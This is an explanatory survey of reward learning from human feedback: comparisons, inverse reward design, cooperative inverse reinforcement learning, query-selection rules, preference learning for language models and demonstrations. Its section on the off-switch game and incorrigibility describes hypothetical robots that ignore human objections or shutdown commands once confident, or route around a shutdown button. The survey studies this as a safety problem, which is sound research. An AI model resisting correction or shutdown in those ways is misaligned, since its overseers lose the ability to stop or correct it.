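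The scale of the reward is also uncertain unless the learner knows how noisy the answers are. Jeon and colleagues multiply every reward in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number, β, which is high for a careful judge and low for an erratic one. Only the product of β and the reward affects the answers, so a gap of 2 points with β = 1 and a gap of 4 points with β = 0.5 both give a probability of 0.88 that the judge prefers the option with the higher reward. The scale doesn't change which flip is best, but it matters when the learner has to weigh the reward against something in other units, such as the minutes a question takes.

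Finally, comparisons provide no information about a feature that never differs between the clips. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug. A person's choice between a path over the rug and a path around it shows whether they want the robot to avoid the rug. But if both paths end at the same goal, the choice doesn't show how much the goal matters. The learner could resolve this uncertainty with another comparison, but only one in which the goal varies.

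Two rewards are interchangeable in practice if their differences could never change anyone's choice. Two rewards are dangerous to confuse when they agree in every situation the person has judged but disagree in a later one.

### A written reward as evidence

A hand-written reward function has the same weakness. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps of dirt and grass, where it works. Then the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

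They propose that the robot treat the formula as evidence about what Alice wants. She chose it because it produced good behaviour on the maps she had in mind. A formula with a large penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so her choice is no evidence against such a penalty. The robot can therefore be fairly sure about grass and very unsure about lava. In symbols,

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right),$$

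where w̃ stands for the weights that Alice wrote, w* for the weights she really intends, and M̃ for the training maps, the lava-free ones that she had in mind. The features φ(ξ) describe a trajectory that the robot would take on those maps if it followed her formula, such as how many squares of grass it crosses. The right side is larger when that trajectory does well by her real intentions, and β measures how good she is at writing formulas. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work back from w̃ to w*.

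For the exact calculation, the robot must work out how it would have behaved under every other formula that Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations, one of which can be interpreted as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out what it would do on the training maps under Alice's formula, then treats this behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times.

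The robot can still enter lava it is unsure about if it only maximises its average estimate of the reward. To make it more cautious, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the path that does best under the worst of them. The unknown constant complicates this choice, because finding the worst case requires comparing rewards across hypotheses, and a hypothesis can look worst merely because all its numbers are lower. The researchers therefore had to set a common reference point, and got the best results by giving the average behaviour on the training maps a value of zero.

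In their simulations, the training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava when its sensors labelled each kind of terrain. It also did well with 50 unlabelled sensor readings, although neither it nor the designer had a category for lava. It did worse when it first had to classify every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes mistook lava for the target. No person wrote any of the formulas, so the experiment doesn't show how well β describes real designers.

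A cautious robot also avoids good things it has never seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the better remedy. For Alice, one question about a picture of lava would be enough. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also assumes that designers choose formulas that work well in the training environment.

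### A game with a shared reward

Alice writes her formula without considering how the robot will interpret it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which the person and the robot can take each other into account. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot starts with a prior over possible rewards and learns from what the person does. A robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

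Because the reward is shared, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so neither needs a separate incentive. The paper also proves that the robot can act optimally while remembering only the current situation and the probability it assigns to each possible reward. This gives a theoretical reason to store a posterior, however it was obtained.

In one example, a person makes two items of stationery, and then a robot makes many more. The robot can produce 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that took this as an expert's choice would conclude that they prefer staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person gives a slightly worse demonstration by making one of each, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so they do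 better overall.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people demonstrate the best behaviour they can, but this example shows that the assumption can fail when people know a robot is learning from them. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot also learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a teacher also visited the second-best. But both kinds of demonstration came from a program with built-in information about how the robot would learn from them, which real people may not have.

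The Off-Switch Game uses the same framework to study whether a robot would let a person stop it. The robot has a plan but doesn't know its value to the person. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a reward of zero, or announce the plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the plan is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. Carrying it out gives an average reward of 0.4. If the person always decides correctly, waiting gives an average of 0.7, which is 0.3 higher, because the person stops a bad plan and the reward is then 0 instead of −1.

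Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational person, this gain from waiting is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The gain shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. If people make mistakes, a confident robot can do better by not waiting. When the robot is 95 per cent confident and the person is right 88 per cent of the time, the expected reward is 0.83 for waiting and 0.90 for acting. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

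### The objection from confidence

A robot that stops listening because it has learned what people want is useful, but a robot can become just as confident when the truth isn't among its hypotheses. Suppose the person judging Hopper also wants it not to damage its joints, and none of the three hypotheses includes joint damage. The posterior probabilities must still add up to 1, so after enough answers they will probably concentrate on whichever hypothesis fits least badly. If the robot is 99.9 per cent confident in "both", one objection from a person who is right 88 per cent of the time lowers that confidence only to 99.3 per cent, and the robot would attribute the objection to human error.

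Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute over it between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky made the objection, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. In the post's example, a machine is certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about their colour. It may readily ask about the colour, but no answer will make it stop making paperclips.

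*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. In one robot out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot read the −50 as 54. This robot prefers the risky action whatever the person tells it about the true value. The error does harm only when the true value is −50, so it does harm in 5 per cent of cases. Even if everything else went perfectly, the losses would outweigh the gains. Adding a shutdown command that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot values shutdown at zero.

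Defenders of the approach reply that this is a problem with the hypotheses, and that any method of learning what people want will fail if it rules out the truth from the start. If the hypotheses included the truth and the robot had enough evidence, its confidence would be justified. Carey accepts that the theorems hold when the prior and the reward function contain no errors. But he argues that people want an off switch for the occasions when something else has gone wrong, so one that works only if the designers made no mistakes is a weak safeguard.

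Another reply is that the robot could check its own hypotheses. If "both" were right and the judge made mistakes 12 per cent of the time, about 6 answers in 50 would contradict it. The probability of seeing 15 contradictions would be less than one in a thousand, so that many should make the robot suspect that something is missing. Carey discusses a related proposal, in which the robot obeys for a while and then tests whether its model predicts the person's orders. A check like this can catch a mistake only after it has affected people's answers, so it would miss one about lava if nobody had yet shown the robot any lava.

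Carey also considers making the robot obey the shutdown command, whatever it believes. In his example, this restores a positive result, averaging 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which the button doesn't work, it will. Rewarding the robot for being shut down, so that it has nothing to lose, works if avoiding the button slightly reduces its reward and fails if avoiding the button slightly increases it.

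*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that, in its model, a robot dealing with people who make mistakes will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. The proof doesn't show that uncertainty is sufficient. The model also assumes that the person and the robot share the same prior, which the paper describes as unlikely in practice.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes replacing a single reward for both the task and obedience with a set of separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent rules out interfering with its off switch before it considers the task. The paper proves that no agent maximising a single reward for both can meet a standard set of requirements for accepting correction in every situation of a certain broad kind, including situations where the agent can tamper with its own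 reward. A robot built with separate rewards could be wrong about backflips and still let someone stop it, provided that its designers had correctly specified what counts as interfering.

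## Which question should the learner ask next?

Once a learner decides to ask a question, it must choose which two behaviours to show. A thousand clips of Hopper make 499,500 possible pairs, and one person might judge a few hundred of them in an afternoon. A selection rule scores the pairs, and the learner shows the person the highest-scoring one. Researchers have proposed many such rules, using different criteria for a good question. Picking pairs at random is a surprisingly strong alternative.

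### Random pairs

Random selection gives every pair the same chance of being chosen. It needs no posterior and almost no computing time, and a mistaken reward model can't distort it. Its weakness is that the expected information from each question is only the average across all pairs.

The benefit of choosing questions depends on the selection rule and on how much the available pairs differ in the information they would give. Suppose one pair in twenty would give 0.32 bits of information about the reward and the others would give none. Random selection gains 0.016 bits per question on average, while a perfect rule gains twenty times as much from its first question. But if every pair would give between 0.25 and 0.32 bits, the best choice gains at most 28 per cent more than a random one.

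### Ensemble disagreement

A learner that keeps an ensemble of reward models can pick the pair on which they disagree most. If network i gives a probability p_i that the person prefers the first clip, and p̄ is the average over all m networks, the score is the variance of the predictions:

$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(p_i - \bar p)^2.$$

Christiano and colleagues called this rule crude. Suppose three networks have each learned a different one of the earlier hypotheses about the backflip (rotation, landing or both). Clip 1 is the spin that ends in a collapse, and clip 2 is the landing without a spin. The networks give probabilities of 0.12, 0.88 and 0.50 that the person picks clip 2, so the variance is about 0.10. For two equally good flips, all three networks give 0.50, so the variance is zero.

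This rule is easy to compute, but the learner never asks about a mistake that all the networks share. The networks can also disagree about things that hardly matter. For example, they may give very different rewards to a clip of Hopper twitching upside down because they started from different random settings and no earlier answer covered anything like it. The person's answer would settle that disagreement but teach the learner little about backflips.

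### Volume removal

Volume removal needs a posterior over reward functions. When the learner applies Bayes' rule, the multiplication shrinks the weight of every hypothesis, most of all those that predicted the answer badly. Volume removal picks the pair with the largest expected shrinkage before the learner divides by the total. For a query Q, the score is

$$V(Q) = 1 - \sum_{q \in Q} P(q \mid Q)^2,$$

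where P(q | Q) is the probability that the person picks option q, averaged over the learner's hypotheses. For two clips, the score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the learner considers both answers equally likely.

This would make sense if people never made mistakes, because an evenly split question would then eliminate half the hypotheses. But Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that when people make mistakes, showing the same clip twice also gets the maximum score. Under every hypothesis, each answer has a 50 per cent chance, so either answer halves the weight of every hypothesis. This removes half the volume, but the probabilities return to their original values when the learner divides by the total.

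Nearly identical pairs cause a similar problem. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Under volume removal, the robot would ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A perfect judge's answer would eliminate half the range, but a real person couldn't see the difference. They argue that the rule worked in earlier studies only because the computer's search for the best pair usually got stuck on a different one.

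### Information gain

Information gain also favours questions whose answers the learner can't predict, but it subtracts the part of the unpredictability that comes from the person:

$$I(Q) = H(\text{answer} \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r, Q)\big].$$

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. A 50–50 answer has an entropy of 1 bit, and an 88–12 answer has 0.53. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward function r, averaged over the learner's hypotheses about r.

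For clips 1 and 2, the person is equally likely to choose either clip when averaged over the three hypotheses, so the first term is 1 bit. If only rotation or only landing counts, the person's choice has an entropy of 0.53 bits. If both count, the clips are equally good and the entropy is 1 bit. The second term is the average of these three entropies, 0.68 bits, so the learner can expect to gain about 0.32 bits of information from the question. For two identical flips, both terms are 1 bit, so the learner gains no information. The learner can't predict the answer to either question, but only the answer about clips 1 and 2 depends on which hypothesis is right.

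| Pair of clips | Probability of the likelier answer | Ensemble disagreement | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin with a collapse, landing without a spin | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.32 bits |
| Two identical flips | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Full flip with a landing, Hopper lying on the ground | 0.91 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.03 bits |

The last pair is easy to judge, but all three hypotheses predict that the person will prefer the flip, so the learner would gain very little from the answer. A question is most informative when each hypothesis predicts an answer with high probability and the predictions differ. Bıyık and colleagues call these questions easy, because the person will have a clear preference whichever hypothesis is right.

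Information gain takes about as much computing as volume removal. Both rules look only one question ahead, because finding the best whole sequence is usually impractical. Ignoring sampling errors, Bıyık and colleagues prove that when the set of possible questions is finite, a learner that always asks the most informative next question gets at least 95 per cent as much information as the best possible sequence one-third as long.

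The rule depends on an accurate model of how people answer. Suppose the person picks clip 2. Showing clip 2 beside clip 3, the full flip with a landing, is now worth 0.12 bits, while showing clips 1 and 2 again is worth 0.20 bits. The rule would therefore repeat the question, although a real person would probably repeat the answer.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from each question's information gain. The penalty can reflect the time an answer takes or the number of similar questions the person has already seen. Bıyık and colleagues show that the learner should stop as soon as every remaining question's penalty exceeds its information gain. If the penalty for each question about Hopper were 0.25 bits, the learner would ask the first one and then stop. Somebody still has to decide how many bits to subtract for each minute of a person's time.

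### Are the questions really easier?

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a car driving near another car, a robot tossing objects into baskets, and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. For each task, they drew 100 random reward functions and had a program answer the questions. Each rule chose from 500,000 random pairs. The researchers measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights. Learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal on all four tasks.

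Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on. But random pairs led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain, so information gain's questions were easier mostly because they avoided the near-identical pairs that volume removal picks.

In some simulations, the person could also answer "about equal". The answer model includes a smallest difference that people can notice. With the chosen setting, the modelled person says "about equal" 46 per cent of the time when two clips are equally good and 22 per cent of the time when they differ by 2 points. The extra option reduced wrong answers and stopped identical clips from getting the best score under volume removal, but information gain still learned faster than volume removal.

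The researchers then tested the rules on 15 people in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced them. People rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they were also significantly less likely to say that they couldn't tell the options apart. After those two tasks, they significantly preferred the behaviour learned through information gain.

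These results show that information gain is better than volume removal for real people. The user study didn't include random pairs, so it doesn't show whether information gain is better than those too. The participants first ranked the features of the task, a step meant to encourage consistent answers, and people who haven't done this may find the questions harder.

### Expected improvement in behaviour

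As with the robot and the page of notes, an answer can provide information without changing what the learner does. The expected value of information, or EVOI, counts only the expected improvement in behaviour:

$$\text{EVOI}(Q) = \sum_{q \in Q} P(q \mid Q)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid q] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

U(a) is the total reward that follows from action a. The first term is the expected reward if the learner hears the answer and then picks the best action. The second is the expected reward if it acts without asking.

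If Hopper can already do a full flip and land, doing so is at least as good as any other option under all three hypotheses. Asking about clips 1 and 2 would provide 0.32 bits of information but would not increase the expected reward, because no answer would change what Hopper should do. If Hopper can manage either a spin or a landing but not both, each has an expected reward of 1.33 points. Asking the question then raises the expected reward to 1.84 points, a gain of about half a point, because the learner can choose the clip that the person picked.

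The main weakness of EVOI is the amount of computation it needs. For every possible question, the learner must work out the best behaviour after every possible answer, and with a neural network this can mean retraining each time. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, avoid this by training on a library of tasks in advance. While running, the robot estimates each action's value under each task and averages the estimates, weighted by its current beliefs.

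This shortcut is too optimistic in assuming that the robot will later act as if it knew the right task, and too pessimistic in assuming that it will never ask another question. Myers and colleagues argue that these errors may partly cancel, because a robot that still doesn't know the task at an important moment can ask then. Their printed formula takes the maximum before averaging over tasks, which would give every question a value of zero, but their description in words matches the formula above.

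Twenty-two people tried the method in a simulated car on a crowded highway. The car asked its passenger to choose between actions, such as slowing down or overtaking, whenever a question was worth more than a set threshold. Two alternative methods asked about the two actions that looked best, one at random moments and the other when the value of its best action was most uncertain.

Among the people who cared most about speed, the car's average speed was 7.9 per cent away from their preference with EVOI, 11.3 per cent with random timing and 14.7 per cent with the uncertainty rule. The uncertainty rule also led to the most questions, about 10 compared with 8 for EVOI and 9 for random timing. More than eight of its questions repeated the one before, probably because the answers often didn't remove the uncertainty that had triggered the questions. People rated EVOI above random timing on every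 survey question, but its advantage over the uncertainty rule was statistically clear only for asking at important moments.

EVOI isn't the best rule if the learner will need the reward function again for a different purpose. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026) personalised the vibrations of a game controller. It compared information gain with a relative of EVOI that scores each pair by the expected reward of its better option. In its illustration, the EVOI-like rule concentrated on one good region, while information gain explored the whole range. The researchers chose information gain because a map of the whole range would still be useful if the user's favourite vibration were unavailable on a later device.

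After 40 comparisons, which took about 13 minutes, the model correctly predicted 92.3 per cent of the answers that 13 people gave to test questions. But each person answered only four test questions, one of them a repeat, and most of the questions compared signals that the model rated far apart. The study had no group that saw random pairs, so it can't show how much the selection rule contributed.

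### Where the candidates come from

A selection rule can only choose among the behaviours available to it. These usually come from the learner's own attempts, which suits Hopper because the clips show what the program currently does. As it improves, the questions move from collapsing to spinning to landing. But a robot that has never gone near lava has no clips of lava to ask about.

A fixed pool is simpler to search. It may contain pairs of random movements, like the 500,000 in the robot simulations, or texts collected earlier. The learner can score every pair in advance, but it can't ask about anything outside the pool.

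The learner can also invent a behaviour and ask about it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which first records random behaviour and trains a model to predict what each action will lead to. It then uses the model to construct imaginary trajectories and asks the user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Finally, it uses the reward learned from these labels to plan the program's actions. The labels are closer to ratings than comparisons, but the researchers note that comparisons would also work.

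ReQueST constructs four kinds of trajectory. The first maximises disagreement among an ensemble of networks, measured by how far each network's prediction lies from the average. For a single label, this measure is equivalent to information gain, with the ensemble approximating the posterior. The second maximises predicted reward, to reveal behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates highly. The third minimises predicted reward, to provide examples of dangerous situations. The fourth differs as much as possible from earlier trajectories, which helps early on, when the networks' disagreement is unreliable.

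Each trajectory τ maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where J is one of the four objectives and p(τ) is how probable the trajectory is according to the model of the world. The number λ controls realism. If it is zero, the trajectory can become a meaningless jumble that the user can't judge. If it is very high, the learner asks only about ordinary events.

Rare events can be the most informative ones to ask about. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a runaway train that can switch tracks. One possible reward function counts the people harmed, and another forbids diverting the train towards anyone. They agree when the other track is empty, and also when the current track has fewer people on it. To tell them apart, the learner has to ask about a case where the other track has at least one person on it but fewer than the current track. Such a case could take a very long time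 to occur by itself.

The researchers tested ReQueST on recognising handwritten digits, moving around a two-dimensional map and a car-racing video game. In the end, it performed at least twice as well as methods adapted from earlier work. On the map, ReQueST detected every unsafe state and its program never entered one, while the other methods detected none and their programs failed 75 per cent of the time.

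A program provided all the labels, so these results don't show whether people can judge imaginary scenes reliably. ReQueST also needs a model that can depict the danger. On a map, any location is a pair of coordinates, so the model can easily construct a visit to an unsafe one. But a model trained on pictures of dirt and grass would probably not generate a picture of lava.

### Does choosing save questions?

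Park and Collins (2026) ran the most direct recent test of how many questions a rule saves, a simulation reported in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. It concerns assistive robots such as exoskeletons, which people wear to help them walk. The user cares about outcomes such as effort, but the robot can only choose control settings and doesn't know in advance what outcomes a setting will produce for that user. Each comparison therefore requires the user to try a new setting, which Park and Collins assume takes two minutes.

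They compared random selection, information gain (which they call mutual information), and their own rule, boundary lookahead. Boundary lookahead predicts what outcome and answer might follow if the user tried a setting. It then calculates how much the result would reduce the learner's uncertainty about a group of other settings that are hard to rank against the last one. A trial can score well because it reveals what the user wants or what the robot's settings do.

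With 30 simulated users and eight outcomes, the researchers estimated how many questions the learner needed before it predicted 90 per cent of preferences correctly:

| Rule | Questions | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| Mutual information | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

Boundary lookahead cut the number of questions by 57 per cent, but answering the rest still takes nearly 14 hours. The test included many pairs whose two options were almost equally good. When the researchers left these out, boundary lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 questions, or 100 minutes. The number of questions can therefore depend more on how precisely the learner needs to know the reward than on which rule it uses.

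Mutual information also needed more questions than random selection on the pairs with the largest differences in reward, and at the highest number of outcomes tested. Park and Collins suggest that with many outcomes, the rule can favor regions where the learner has little data and its hypotheses make conflicting predictions. Ensemble disagreement has the same weakness, and using a proper posterior doesn't remove it.

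After 1,000 questions, boundary lookahead and mutual information led to similarly good final settings, but boundary lookahead did better when the researchers later restricted which settings the robot could use. The learner coped reasonably well with outcomes that the user didn't care about, but its errors rose sharply when an outcome that did matter was missing. No real person has yet used the system. People who answer questions for hours may get tired or change their minds, so the savings in practice could be quite different.

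### Choosing comparisons for language models

For language models, a comparison usually consists of two responses to the same prompt, and the learner can often choose from a large collection of these pairs. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study the label complexity, which is the number of answers a learner needs before it can correctly predict the preferred response in every pair.

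To predict a preference, the learner has to know which response has the higher reward, but not by how much. Suppose it estimates that one response is ahead by 3 points, give or take 2. The range is wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so another answer is unnecessary. If the estimated lead is 0.2 points, give or take 0.5, the range is much narrower but the learner still doesn't know which response is better. Several earlier methods would ask about the first pair because its range is wider. Zhao and Jun pick the pair with the largest value of

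$$D(z) - |\hat g(z)|,$$

where ĝ(z) is the estimated reward gap for pair z and D(z) is the margin of error. The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.3, so the learner asks about the second.

The number of answers needed for a pair grows with the inverse square of its gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many answers. In one example, the learner has to estimate d unrelated gaps, all equal to 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A rule based only on the margins of error spreads its questions almost evenly and needs about d/ε² answers. The new rule soon stops asking about the large gaps and needs about d + 1/ε². With ten gaps and ε = 0.1, the totals are 1,000 and 110, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a second, more elaborate algorithm, the researchers proved that the main term in the number of answers it needs is within a constant factor of the best possible,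 as long as the true gaps aren't too large.

This approach seeks out pairs that are nearly tied, but that doesn't necessarily conflict with the advice to ask easy questions, because tied responses can still be very different. A spin without a landing may be tied with a landing without a spin, and the person's choice between them shows how much each feature counts. If the pair is two identical flips, the answer is worthless. Still, people may answer almost at random when two responses are nearly tied, and then the learner needs many answers to find out which they prefer.

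Zhao and Jun tested their simple rule on Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a final layer that turned its description of each response into a reward. Over 50 runs, their rule predicted held-out preferences better than random selection and four other methods. They also used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Their rule again did better on average, but some differences were small enough to be due to chance.

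Uncertainty sampling, a popular approach that asks only about the closest calls, gave mixed results. On the human data it started slowly but almost caught up. On artificial data it did much worse than every other method, including random selection. Forty of the 100 artificial pairs were hard in the same way, so the learner kept asking about that one difference and neglected the others.

### When random selection does as well

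*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing which comparisons to make. The study used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. In each round, the model wrote several responses to each prompt, a judge compared some of them, and the model learned from the results. The active method first picked the prompts on which the model's responses were most uncertain, then the pairs of responses with the largest estimated gap in reward.

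The active method had no consistent advantage over random pairs across four models with up to 7 billion parameters and several judges. In one test with GPT-5-mini as the judge, it did worse. It also took about 20 times as long per round. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models already contain so much knowledge that they need only a small adjustment, which nearly any pair of their own responses can provide. If so, the pairs in the pool hardly differ in value, and no rule for choosing among them can help much.

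The active method did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When it trained on harmlessness with random pairs, its accuracy on general tests fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with one judge, because some runs collapsed. With the active method, its accuracy barely changed. The difference was much smaller for stronger models.

The study is good evidence against this particular method, but weaker evidence against active querying in general. The method picks pairs with a large estimated gap, where the learner already expects to know the answer, and many of these pairs would score low on information gain. The judges were also programs, whose answers take little time to get. If a doctor needs ten minutes to compare two pieces of medical advice, even a modest reduction in the number of questions could justify a lot of computing.

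Other recent results are more favourable. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that choosing responses actively matched or beat fixed selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the data. Two of their selection rules favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, because such pairs seem to be good training material. This aim differs from reducing uncertainty about the reward, since a pair can teach a language model to write better even if the better response was easy to predict.

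In robotics, too, random selection sometimes works better than active querying, as it did on some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks. It is hardest to beat when most pairs are about equally informative, when the reward model is too inaccurate to identify the informative ones, or when answers cost less than the computing needed to choose the questions. Active querying helps most when useful pairs are rare and each answer takes a person a long time.

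### Asking in words

A learner that can use language could ask a question instead of showing pairs, such as "Does it matter whether Hopper lands on its foot?" A clear answer might give the learner as much information as several comparisons. The person might also reply that the robot shouldn't damage its joints, which none of the three hypotheses includes. The learner could then add a new hypothesis, which it couldn't do from comparisons because they only shift probability among the hypotheses it already has.

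*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) proposes generative active task elicitation, in which a language model asks such questions. The model can ask an open question or invent a borderline case for the person to judge, then use the whole conversation to predict what the person would decide. The paper compares this with having people write their own instructions or label examples. It argues that questions bring out details that people wouldn't think to write down.

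But a language model that makes up its own questions has no explicit posterior, so it can't calculate how useful an answer would be. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) addresses this with a system called OPEN, which keeps a posterior over the person's preferences, uses it to choose questions and has a language model phrase them. OPEN's pairwise questions were more informative than those a language model chose alone. Given the same questions and answers, OPEN also predicted people's preferences better than a language model did.

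When a language model made the predictions, open questions worked far better than pairwise ones. Switching to OPEN's Bayesian predictor helped even more, but that predictor couldn't use open answers. To use open answers in a Bayesian predictor, a learner would need the probability of each possible reply under each reward function. The Bradley-Terry model provides this for a choice between two clips, but not for an open answer that mentions Hopper's joints.

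Open questions also require the person to describe the goal, and they may leave out the landing, as the researchers' formula did. Borderline cases avoid some of this difficulty because the person only has to judge an example. The learner could first ask an open question to find out which features might matter, then use comparisons to work out how much each one counts.

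## What do demonstrations leave out, and what do they still add?

A person can show a robot how to carry coffee across a table by guiding its arm. One demonstration rules out most of the ways the arm could move, while a learner that starts with comparisons may spend its first dozen questions on movements that all spill the coffee. But a demonstration only shows what one person did, in one situation, with the skill they had. A learner that copies it can fail when the situation changes or when it lacks the person's skill, and a learner that tries to infer the goal from it can infer the wrong one.

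### Situations that nobody showed

Imitation learning is most reliable in situations like those in the demonstrations. A small mistake puts the robot in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another, so it can drift far from anything the person showed.

Suppose a robot has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the demonstrated path at each step and can't find its way back. On average, it would spend about 11 steps off the path in a 50-step task and about 37 in a 100-step task. Skilled demonstrators can make this problem worse because they may never make the mistakes the robot needs to see corrected, such as tipping a cup and then steadying it.

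The world can also change in ways the person didn't anticipate. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving car that learns to merge from a few demonstrations. The car then meets an aggressive driver unlike any in its training, and it causes an accident by following the person's example.

A robot can recover from small slips better with inverse reinforcement learning. If it has inferred that a cup should stay upright, it can work out how to steady the cup, even if nobody has shown it how. But this only works if the inferred reward is right, and a demonstration provides little evidence about rewards far from the path the person took.

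### A learner that can't do what the expert does

In Christiano's example, an expert quickly builds towers out of blocks, and they stay up 99 per cent of the time. A clumsier learner working at the same speed knocks its tower over every time, so it should slow down.

However, the expert never builds slowly, and one in a hundred of the expert's towers falls. If training rewards the learner for doing things the expert might have done, a fast tower that falls is therefore a better match than a slow tower that stands.

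Inverse reinforcement learning can have the same problem. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed a method that looks for a weighted sum of features on which the expert outscores every strategy the learner has tried. It then trains the learner to score well on that sum, and repeats both steps until it can find no sum that separates the learner from the expert. The method assumes the learner can maximise any such sum as well as the expert can.

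Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes what might happen when this assumption fails. In a video game, a human player sometimes collects a star, but the learner can't learn to do this. Because collecting stars distinguishes the human from the learner, the method rewards it. The learner may then chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score another way.

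One remedy is for the expert to adapt to the learner by working out what marks their own behavior as human, then trying to do well without it. In the video game, they would stop collecting stars. With the blocks, they would build more slowly. This is easy enough when the difference is obvious, but finding a method that suits a clumsy robot may be harder than doing the task, because it can take a deep understanding of what the robot can and can't do.

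Abbeel and Ng's method also can't do better than the expert, and it copies every quirk that its features can measure. According to Arbital, imitation can exceed ordinary human ability because experts can use AI systems to help them demonstrate. But AI-assisted demonstrations don't help a learner that can't reproduce them.

### When people don't want their own behaviour copied

Many people find it hard to demonstrate a task with a robot arm. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, had 15 people steer a seven-jointed arm from a keyboard, and many struggled. A learner that assumes every movement is deliberate will treat accidental movements as evidence of what the person wants.

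Random errors in demonstrations matter less if the learner expects them. Consistent differences between what people do and what they want are harder to handle. Palan and colleagues cite *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* by Basu and colleagues (2017), which found that people didn't want self-driving cars to drive as aggressively as they did themselves. More demonstrations wouldn't fix this, because they would all show the same aggressive style and make the learner more confident that the person wanted it.

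Bıyık and colleagues point to a similar problem with risk, citing *When Humans Aren't Optimal* by Kwon and colleagues (2020). That paper showed that people consistently avoid or seek risks depending on what they stand to gain or lose, even when another choice would be better.

Suppose one route always makes a delivery robot 10 minutes late. Another makes it 25 minutes late half the time and on time otherwise, for an average delay of 12.5 minutes. If a person steers the robot down the second route and the learner assumes that this was the best choice, it will infer that being 25 minutes late is less than twice as bad as being 10 minutes late. The person may think that, or they may just dislike accepting a certain delay.

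Comparisons avoid some of these problems because people judge what the robot does rather than what they would do. A passenger can find a merge too aggressive even if they would have merged the same way themselves. But comparisons don't remove every bias. If the learner described the two delivery routes and asked which was better, the person might choose the gamble again.

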